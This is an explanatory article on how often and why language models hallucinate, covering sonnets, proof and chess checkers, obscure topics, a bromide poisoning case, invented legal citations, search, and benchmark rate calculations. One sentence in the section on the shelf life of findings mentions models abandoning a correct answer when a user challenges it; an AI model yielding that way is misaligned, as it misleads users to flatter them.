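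Even the formal rules of a sonnet are less strict than those of chess, which allow no exceptions for artistic effect. Shakespeare's Sonnet 99 has fifteen lines, Sonnet 126 has twelve, and the lines of Sonnet 145 have eight syllables instead of ten, so a strict checker would reject all three.

Sonnets carry a relatively low risk of false assertions mainly because most of them make few factual claims, not because models write them well. A chatbot's sonnet might have uneven meter, a forced rhyme and a clichéd closing couplet, but none of these flaws could mislead a reader about the world.

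### A sonnet about a real person

This protection disappears when the poem is about real events. Ada Lovelace, who wrote about the computing machine that Charles Babbage designed, died in London in 1852. Suppose a model is writing a sonnet about her life and has ended an earlier line with the word "see". The rhyme scheme now calls for the same sound, and the model writes:

"She died in London, eighteen fifty-three."

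The false line has ten syllables, with the stresses in the right places, and it rhymes with "see". The true line, "She died in London, eighteen fifty-two", has the same metre but does not rhyme. A program that scored only metre and rhyme would score the false line higher.

Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the word "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with it. A model that works this way could in principle choose a date by its sound and then write a sentence to fit, but the experiment on rhyme didn't involve dates, so this is only a possibility. A model could also get the year wrong in the ordinary way, by guessing when it doesn't know, which is more likely if the subject is a person little has been written about.

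Readers may also be less alert to errors in verse. A family might ask for a sonnet to read at a grandfather's funeral and give only his name, his trade and the town where he lived. To fill fourteen lines, the model may invent a wartime medal, a rose garden and a marriage of fifty years. These details suit the genre and would work well in a poem about a fictional character, but mourners will take them as claims about a man they knew.

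Suppose a poem about someone's grandfather invents a medal for him. Under the definition by Liu and colleagues, the medal is a hallucination if the reference world is the grandfather's life, but not if it is an imaginary one. The poem's text may be identical in both cases, so checking its form can't show whether the medal is a hallucination.

Users are safer giving the model the facts the poem should mention and asking it to add no others. They can then rewrite each claim in the poem as a plain sentence, such as "Ada Lovelace died in 1853", and look it up. Checking fourteen lines this way takes a few minutes, but it removes much of the convenience that made a sonnet seem safe to request.

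### What automatic checkers add

A checker can improve a model as well as catch its mistakes. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a system that joins a language model to a chess network and explains its moves in words. They trained it in rounds. In each round, QUEEN analysed the positions after several candidate moves, and another language model combined these analyses into a new explanation. Stockfish compared the lines of play in the old and new explanations, and the researchers discarded the new explanation if its first differing move was illegal or worse. They then trained QUEEN on the remaining new explanations.

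After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, far above those of the general chatbots. The quality of its prose did not improve as much. The table compares the models' moves in ordinary positions with a score for whether their explanations used chess ideas correctly and without hallucinations.

| Model | First moves that were not mistakes | Correct use of chess ideas (1 to 5) |
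|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 97.1% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.6% | 2.94 |

QUEEN chose the best moves but scored lowest for its explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the explanations and may have favoured writing like its own. But Bhaskar and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the low score. Stockfish could reject a bad move, but nothing in the training reliably rejected false remarks about a fork or a pin, so they could survive from one round to the next. Training with a checker improves what the checker measures but may leave the rest unreliable.

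Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually thoroughly. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. When a model writes a proof in English, it can cover a missing step with "it clearly follows that", and a tired reader may accept it. In a Lean proof, the same gap produces an error, however confident the surrounding text is.

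Wrong guesses do less harm when software can check them. A program can discard failed attempts at a formal proof and show the user nothing until one passes, so the failures use only computing time. It can likewise reject an illegal chess move and ask for another. It can't check a guessed birthday this way unless it has a reliable register of births, in which case it could look up the date instead.

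But a proof checker establishes only that the proof fits the formal statement. Suppose a user wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The statement should be that for every number N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. A model might instead write:

For every N there are primes p and q, both greater than N, with p ≤ q ≤ p + 2.

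This allows p and q to be the same number, a mistake that is easy to miss. It therefore requires only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago. Lean would accept a correct proof of it. If the model then said in English that it had proved there are infinitely many twin primes, that claim would be false, even though the proof was correct.

Chess has a simpler version of the same problem. If a user leaves out a pawn when typing in a position, the engine's analysis will be correct, but for the wrong position. In both cases somebody has to compare the formal input with what the user meant, because the checker receives only the formal input. This usually takes much less work than checking everything by hand. A mathematician can read the one-line statement about primes in a minute and notice the missing condition, even if the proof runs to thousands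 of lines.

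## Obscure and subtle topics, and what looking things up corrects

Obscure and subtle topics are hard for chatbots for different reasons. The training data contains little about an obscure topic, so a model often lacks the fact and invents one. A subtle topic may be covered in thousands of pages, but its true and false answers use nearly the same words, so a model can easily give the wrong one. Searching the web is a good way to find missing facts, but it is less effective at keeping a model from confusing two similar answers.

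### Little-known subjects

Two groups of researchers measured the effect of rarity in 2023. Alex Mallen and colleagues, who wrote the PopQA questions mentioned earlier, estimated each subject's popularity from its Wikipedia page views. Models did much worse on unpopular subjects, and larger models improved mainly on the popular ones. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues instead counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with that number. When they retrained a model without some of these documents, it did worse on the related questions, so the documents themselves affected accuracy.

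Those models are long out of date, but Cheang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 when they compared subjects by Wikipedia page views.

A biography of a little-known person is a hard test because it requires many rare facts at once. Richard Hershberger wrote in an August 2025 comment on Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* that he regularly asks chatbots for a three-paragraph biography of Tom Miller, a professional baseball player of the 1870s. Hershberger wrote the only page on the web that gives more than Miller's playing statistics, so he knows what a true answer could contain.

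ChatGPT could not find the page and invented a biography of Miller. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, usually found the page but summarised it oddly and inconsistently. Claude wrote an accurate biography and picked out the interesting parts. This was one person's informal test of products that have since changed, but few people could have judged the answers as well as the tester did.

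A model without Hershberger's page can still write three paragraphs about Miller. Much has been written about other ballplayers of the period, so the model can give him a typical home town, injury and early death. To catch the errors, a reader would have to find the page that ChatGPT missed, which would make the chatbot unnecessary.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, asked whether hallucinations come from missing facts. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, including biographies, summaries, computer code and scientific references. Software split each answer into small claims and checked them against a suitable source, such as the official index of Python packages. Between 4% and 86% of the facts GPT-4 stated were hallucinated, depending on the task. A model's ranking on one task poorly predicted its ranking on others.

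These models are old too, so the classification of errors is now more useful than the rates. For some of the hallucinations, the researchers searched large collections of pretraining text for the facts concerned and sorted the errors into three types:

| What the training text contained | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | A | The wrong college for a US senator |
| An incorrect fact, or a fact that the model took out of context | B | A software package that does not exist |
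| Neither | C | A detail the model made up by over-generalising |

The training text often contained the senators' colleges. It also contained the names of many non-existent packages, which the models had apparently copied. Missing facts are therefore only one cause of hallucination. Some Type A errors may still come from rarity, because a fact can be in the text but appear only once or twice.

The risk also does not rise steadily as a subject becomes more obscure. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models short questions about real but little-known artworks and research papers, such as works by minor artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about invented ones. The questions used the same wording for both, yet models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the real ones.

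Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known paper leaves some traces in the training data, while an invented one leaves none. These traces may make a title familiar without supplying the paper's contents. Claude's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers fits this explanation. The experiment is small, with only 50 questions in each group, and results varied by model. GPT-5.2 abstained much more when it reasoned before answering, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

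Rare diseases are subjects of this kind, because few documents describe them even though they are real and have names. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models hallucinated more about rare conditions that their training data seldom covered. In a study described in PsyPost's *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors*, citation errors were also most common when the topic was obscure. A patient with a rare disease who asks for an explanation and references may therefore get errors in both, and have fewer doctors nearby who could spot them.

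### The salt that is poisonous in food

A 60-year-old man developed bromide poisoning after replacing the table salt in his diet with another salt. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism' syndrome* (2025) describes the case, which his doctors reported in a medical journal.

The man had been reading about the harms of too much table salt, or sodium chloride. He noticed that all the advice was about cutting down on sodium, and he decided to eliminate chloride instead. By his account, he read in a ChatGPT response that chloride could be swapped for bromide. He bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and impairs nerve cells, and he arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He later had hallucinations and tried to escape from the hospital.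 He recovered after treatment with fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic.

Both salts are well-known subjects. Chlorine and bromine are next to each other in the same column of the periodic table, they form similar salts with sodium, and chemistry textbooks constantly discuss them together. The doctors thought the swap probably makes sense for cleaning. "Bromide" is therefore a likely continuation of "chloride can be replaced with", and it is correct in much of the text a model learns from, but it is dangerous as advice about food.

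Even the hospital's blood test gave a falsely high chloride reading, because the large amount of bromide in the man's blood had interfered with the measurement.

Nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told the man, because the doctors did not have his chat log. From the dates, they could tell only that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He may not have mentioned food in his question, or he may have overlooked a qualification in the answer. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide, which makes the man's account plausible but does not confirm it. The reply included a remark that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

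It is debatable whether an answer like the one the doctors got is a hallucination. Under the definition by Liu and colleagues, "bromide can replace chloride" is false if the reference world is human nutrition, but may be true if it is cleaning chemistry. The answer's fault is that it doesn't say which use it applies to. A chemist could safely leave that out when talking to another chemist, but a chatbot usually cannot identify who is asking.

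The usual warning signs would not have helped. The subject is well documented, and the doctors got the same suggestion when they asked again, so repeating the question might only have produced the same answer. It would have been safer to ask a more specific question, such as "Is it safe to eat sodium bromide instead of table salt?" This includes the purpose and, like the direct question about porcelain in breast milk, can be answered with a plain "no".

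### A real case cited for the wrong point

Legal citations can be wrong in a similarly subtle way. In April 2025, Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled on a motion in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.* A man representing himself had asked the court to order the other side to hand over evidence, a process called discovery. His motion cited a case known as *Terramar* for the point that the court has broad discretion in settling discovery disputes.

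*Terramar* is a real decision of the same court, but it concerned a request to dismiss a lawsuit and had nothing to do with discovery. Many American judges have made the point attributed to it. Only the link between the case and the point is false, so someone who merely checks that *Terramar* exists will find nothing wrong.

The motion also attributed quotations to two other real cases that do not contain them. Will searched a legal database for one of the quotations, "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery", and found it only in the motion. When she asked ChatGPT for a Delaware decision containing the sentence, it directed her to *Terramar* for a similar sentence. This supports her suspicion that the man had used AI. It also suggests that the model linked *Terramar* with discovery more than once, much as Barack Obama's name can lead a model to "Chicago". If so, asking the same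 chatbot to check the citation would have confirmed the mistake.

Such errors are common in the cases that courts have noticed. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reviewed incidents up to mid-December 2025. Invented citations were the most frequent type, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common.

### How a search changes the answer

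When a chatbot with web search receives a question, the model first writes a search query. Ordinary software sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the text the model has to continue. The model may request more searches or open some of the pages before it replies. Researchers call this general approach retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It works because the text now contains the missing fact, which makes the right words much more probable.

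Two 2023 studies, one by Mallen and colleagues and one by Kandpal and colleagues, found that retrieval helped most with rare subjects. Newer systems do very well on short questions with one clear answer. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, whereas GPT-5 got about half of them right without looking anything up in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. About 3% of SimpleQA's answers are probably wrong, so scores can't improve much further.

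A search can still fail because it finds nothing, because it finds a poor source, or because the model misreads a good one. The error rate can be written as

error rate = (1 − f) × g + f × m

where f is the chance that the search finds a source with the right answer, g is the chance that the model states something false when it doesn't, and m is the chance that the model misreads the source when it does. Suppose, for example, that f is 0.9, g is 0.8 and m is 0.1. The error rate is then 0.08 + 0.09, or 17%. A perfect search engine would lower it only to 10%, because the model would still misread one source in ten. A model that always abstained after a failed search would do slightly better, at 9%, without finding a single extra source.

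ChatGPT's biography of Tom Miller is an example of a model finding nothing and writing anyway. Hershberger's other standard question, which asks for the pitcher Bobby Mathews's 1886 earned run average, got better results. Anyone can look up that figure in a table. Claude answered that it could not work out the figure and pointed to the page that contained it. Perplexity gave the right figure, 3.96. But when Hershberger asked for the 1878 figure, Perplexity gave one for that year too, although Mathews did not play for a major league team in 1878. Perplexity should have rejected the question's premise, since no source could have supplied that number.

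An accurate source can still be wrong for the question. For example, someone who asks about substitutes for chloride may get a reply based on a page about cleaning products. Models also tend to accept what is in the text they are given, as the Mount Sinai experiment with hospital notes showed. Mallen and colleagues got better results when a model looked up only the less popular subjects than when it looked up everything, because retrieved passages sometimes misled it on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

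Software can almost completely prevent invented references. Academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit retrieve real papers from an index and use ordinary code, not the language model, to verify each citation. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the Singapore Management University library, tested 100 references from such tools and found that they almost never invented one. He still found small errors in publication details, which came from the index, and real papers cited for claims they do not support. A simple lookup can't catch that second problem, because checking whether a paper supports a claim requires reading it.

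### What HalluHard found

Ravichander and colleagues had checked only whether the references in an answer existed, and left checking whether they supported the answer for later work. HalluHard tests both. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

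Outside programming, the researchers sampled up to five claims from each answer and checked each claim in four steps:

1. A model extracts the claim together with the source cited for it.
2. It searches the web for the source, in up to five rounds, and downloads full pages and PDF files where necessary.
3. Software selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A model decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.

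A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The paper exists and does describe a set of difficult factual questions, but the questions were required to have answers that do not change over time. This error is as subtle as the *Terramar* one, and a reader would need to open the paper to notice it.

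Because programming answers rarely cite anything, the researchers instead counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it tried to install, import or use something that does not exist. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
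| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude did slightly worse at programming.

These percentages include true claims with the wrong source, which is reasonable for a test of citations but makes the rates higher than they would be in a test of facts alone. The judge is also imperfect. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours on just over 120 claims, and the judge agreed with them 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so people find some of these decisions difficult too.

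Fan and colleagues also counted the two kinds of failure separately on the research questions. With search, the share of claims whose reference was missing or wrong fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share whose source did not support them fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. So even with search, at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims cited a real source that did not support them.

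One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open directly from the search results. They may have found the right paper but described it after reading only a short extract. Claude cited more encyclopedias and similar reference works, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between the two. Claude's lower rate may therefore be partly due to easier sources, and it may not be more reliable for a researcher who needs the original papers.

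In the three fields that required citations, the hallucination rate rose from one answer to the next within a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. This looks like the snowballing described earlier, because the model's wrong citation has become part of the text it continues. Starting a new conversation at least removes that citation. In programming, the rate fell as the conversation went on, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower and left the model less to invent.

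More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude's stayed at about 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources when they reasoned for longer, so they had more chances to get one wrong.

### Search tools for lawyers

Legal research companies sell AI tools that retrieve real cases before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, which found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those tests are at least a year old, so the products may have improved. HalluHard took most of its legal questions from the same study, and the two general-purpose models it tested with search had rates of 33%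 and 36%. These results don't show that general models are worse, because HalluHard also includes follow-up questions and counts claims differently.

A Delaware dispute over legal fees shows that an unsupported claim can survive a correction. In January 2026, according to the July 2026 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, the defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented citations and quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the brief and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

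For example, the corrected brief still cited a real case, *Perconti*, for the principle that fiduciaries, people who manage something on others' behalf, almost always have a financial stake in the organisations they serve. Will wrote that the principle does not appear in the case, which is about someone using a company's money for personal benefit. Both subjects involve fiduciaries, companies and private gain, so the citation looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't read the case.

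*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the tool as Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product. The lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court later ordered him to pay $2,500. Although the tool could search, it may not have opened *Perconti* before describing it, so the error may have come from failing to look up the case rather than misreading it. Either way, reading the decision would have exposed the error.

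### What a count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the number of cases at 712 at the end of December 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

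Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally includes a case only if the court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough, although the database includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that the judge did not mention. It also counts cases rather than citations, so a brief with ten invented decisions adds one to the total.

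The count shows that the problem is real and occurs in many countries, but it is much less useful for comparing those countries. On 10 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed were American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), but Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is especially good because court records there are easier to obtain. Nadia Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so the database is also a poor guide to lawyers' habits.

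The quarterly figures for 2026 suggest an improvement. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which is plausible, but some of it may be due to a delay in finding cases. The database also lists 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than it contained at the end of 2025, so he apparently found many of those decisions months afterwards. He will probably find more from recent quarters too.

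An error rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of court filings that people wrote with AI. Nobody has that number, though Brinsa describes how Stanford researchers tried to estimate part of it. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of lawyers' complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) that showed signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If lawyers elsewhere have taken up AI as quickly, a falling number of cases would mean the risk per AI-assisted filing has fallen even faster. But the estimate is uncertain. On one sample, changing a single setting in the detection software raised the share it flagged from roughly 10% to roughly 98%, so the researchers had to calibrate it against known examples.

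Fortune (2026) reports that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained at least one invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These rates show that the problem has grown in published papers, but they do not measure how often a model invents a reference, because they also depend on how many authors use AI and how carefully they check its output. The rate in journals could rise even while models improved, because more authors were using them. The rates also leave out real papers cited for claims they do not make, which no program can find just by checking whether a title exists.

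## How often current models invent facts, and how the rates are calculated

Published hallucination rates for language models range from a few per cent to over 90%. Some of this range reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers set up their tests. Hard questions lead to more errors than everyday ones, such as those parents ask about anaesthesia. GPT-5 did far better on SimpleQA with web search than without it. Even when two researchers give the same model the same questions, their rates can differ widely if they divide the number of wrong answers by different totals.

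### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, measures hallucination with AA-Omniscience, a test made up of short factual questions. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, according to Artificial Analysis' results page for that version, *AA-Omniscience*.

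In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1, for which it had removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, corrected faulty or ambiguous ones, and added new ones. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A model answers each one once, in its own words and without search or other tools. The questions are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

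An answer can be correct, partly correct or incorrect, or the model can decline to give one. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so an error costs one point. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

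This rate measures how often a model states something false when it fails to give the right answer, which is useful for judging whether the model abstains when it should. But it isn't the chance that a user will get a false answer.

### Converting the rate

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on the first version of the test. To find the share of all its answers that were wrong, multiply the hallucination rate by the share of questions it did not get right:

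0.86 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.37

GPT-5.5 answered 57 of every 100 questions correctly and about 37 incorrectly. It gave a partial answer or none to the other six. The table shows how the choice of denominator changes the rate.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5.5's rate |
|---|---|
| All questions | 37% |
| Questions it attempted | 37–39% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 86% |

The middle figure depends on how many of the six were partial answers. Someone who took 86% as the chance of a false answer would overestimate it by more than a factor of two. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini answered 76.8% of the plain questions wrongly and left 2.6% unanswered, which would give it a hallucination rate of 97% by the same formula.

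Accuracy alone can be just as misleading. In the original study by Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly, and Grok 4 about 39%.

### The models of late 2026

The table gives version 1.1 results for four recent models from Anthropic and Google, taken from the company's current results page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong.

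| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Because the published figures are rounded, Fable's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

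Fable gave the most correct answers and Argon the fewest wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Compared with Carbon, Fable gave about 21 more right answers per 100 questions and about seven more wrong ones. With a penalty of one point per error, Fable is well ahead. At about three points the two would be level, and above that Carbon would score higher.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts its accuracy between 65% and 79%. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 50%.

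The leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to compare. In October, Artificial Analysis named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 the best of them, and expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to overtake both once its developer released the weights. But the announcement gives no AA-Omniscience results for these three models. It ranks them on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of that score, so a low place on the index doesn't show that a model invents more facts.

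None of these rates applies directly to ordinary use. The models had to answer from memory, and Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy. Someone who asks a chatbot about well-known subjects, with search switched on, should get false answers far less often than the rates in the table.

### The 4.2% reported for Gemini 4 Carbon

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Google's model hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions. Artificial Analysis lists a similar rate for Carbon, 4%, but only at the medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, which put Carbon at the top of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking in October, the rate was 11%. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) had already noted at the launch that Carbon's rate was higher than Argon's.

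The 4.2% is also a share of only the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly, not of all the factual questions. Voss describes it as the lowest rate among models with an accuracy of at least 45%, so at most 55% of the questions were in that group. Carbon therefore gave wrong answers to no more than 0.042 × 0.55, or 2.3%, of all the questions. The report makes the medium setting look worse than it was, and readers who use the high setting may expect too low a rate.

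Reasoning for longer doesn't always have this effect. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 77% to 79% between the high and max settings, while its share of wrong answers stayed at 12–13%. The extra reasoning may have led Carbon to give answers that it would otherwise have withheld, some of them wrong.

### Knowing more and guessing less

Models' knowledge has improved much more steadily than their willingness to abstain. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 39% to 57%, but so did the hallucination rate, from 81% to 86%. OpenAI then reduced guessing. In September, LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a significant reduction in hallucinations. The model's rate the following month was 50%, far below GPT-5.5's, although the test had changed slightly in between. Among Google's models, Carbon knew more than Argon but also guessed more.

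A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the Artificial Analysis results, at 1%. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%.

Part of the problem is the formula, which divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to answer correctly. This means that learning a fact can raise the rate. Out of 100 questions, Fable gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and leaves nine unanswered or partly answered, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or 57%. If it learned the answers to five of the nine, it would still make 12 errors, but its rate would rise to 12 out of 16, or 75%.

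This improvement would lower Fable's score on the Intelligence Index. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Fable would gain half a point for the five new correct answers and lose about 0.9 points for its higher hallucination rate, even though it gave no more false answers than before.

The share of wrong answers out of all questions doesn't have this flaw, and it fell from about 49% for GPT-5 to about 37% for GPT-5.5. The rate fell because GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly. When it didn't have the right answer, it was no more likely than GPT-5 to decline to give one.

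### Right once and right every time

A model can also give a false answer to a question it usually gets right. Google DeepMind released a test of this on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people would find easy, some of them with pictures. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph that have no steam rising from them.

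The researchers first collected social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models, including some on questions with false premises. They then wrote new prompts and tried each one four times on five models. They kept a prompt only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and the mistake would strike people as absurd. The prompts come in groups of four, with a first question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

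Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure, which gives credit if any of several attempts succeeds, but they averaged 85.8% on a strict measure, which requires success on repeated attempts and on related prompts. The gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least.

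The more questions a model answers, the more likely it is to make at least one mistake. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot a simple arithmetic question a hundred times. At the same 97% rate, it would have only a 5% chance of answering correctly every time.

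OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the strict measure, at 92.4%. In the other 7.6% of groups, it failed at least once. Its single answers were wrong much less often, since the top five models all had error rates of 2–4%. Faisal again confuses groups with single answers when he concludes that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time".

Those rates are also not typical of easy questions. The exam excluded any prompt that all five trial models had answered correctly every time, which probably rules out most simple questions.

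Inconsistency differs from ignorance because the model can produce the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Asking it a hundred more times would have produced the right date only by luck, and nothing would have distinguished that date from the wrong ones. A model that counts a set of mugs correctly 97% of the time needs no new information, and taking the most common of several answers will nearly always give the right count. Someone who asks only once can't tell whether a wrong answer came from ignorance or inconsistency.

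The lenient measure may overstate what models can do, because a guess at the number of mugs in a picture has a fair chance of being right. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and longer reasoning helped much less with them than with text. Miscounting mugs is a different problem from inventing a fact, so the exam is better evidence about general reliability than about hallucination.

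A company that designs a test may have an interest in the results. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raised this concern about an earlier Google test, on which Google's model came first. An OpenAI model leads the new test, so it doesn't obviously favour Google. The test may even put Google at a slight disadvantage, because two of the five models used to decide which prompts to keep were versions of Gemini.

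### How long known weaknesses last

Many experiments on hallucination use models that are now out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) examined how quickly such results age. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to see how the effect changed in newer models.

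A finding counted as expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by the end of September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger. The expired ones include trouble counting letters and a tendency to give up a correct answer when a user challenges it.

Queen and Zou report that most of the findings had either expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. Vladimir Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, gives an average of 16 months for the nearly half that disappeared. More than half had not expired, although many of those had weakened, so Turner (2026) overstates the result in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* by writing that most of the claims stopped being true after a few months.

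One of the expired findings was about invented references. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, those two models rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did.

This is strong evidence of progress on one well-known problem, but the test checked only whether the cited works existed. A model could pass it and still cite a real paper for a claim the paper does not contain, which was the more common failure in HalluHard when models could search. Two closely related problems, invented software packages and hallucinations in specialised fields, had lessened but not disappeared.

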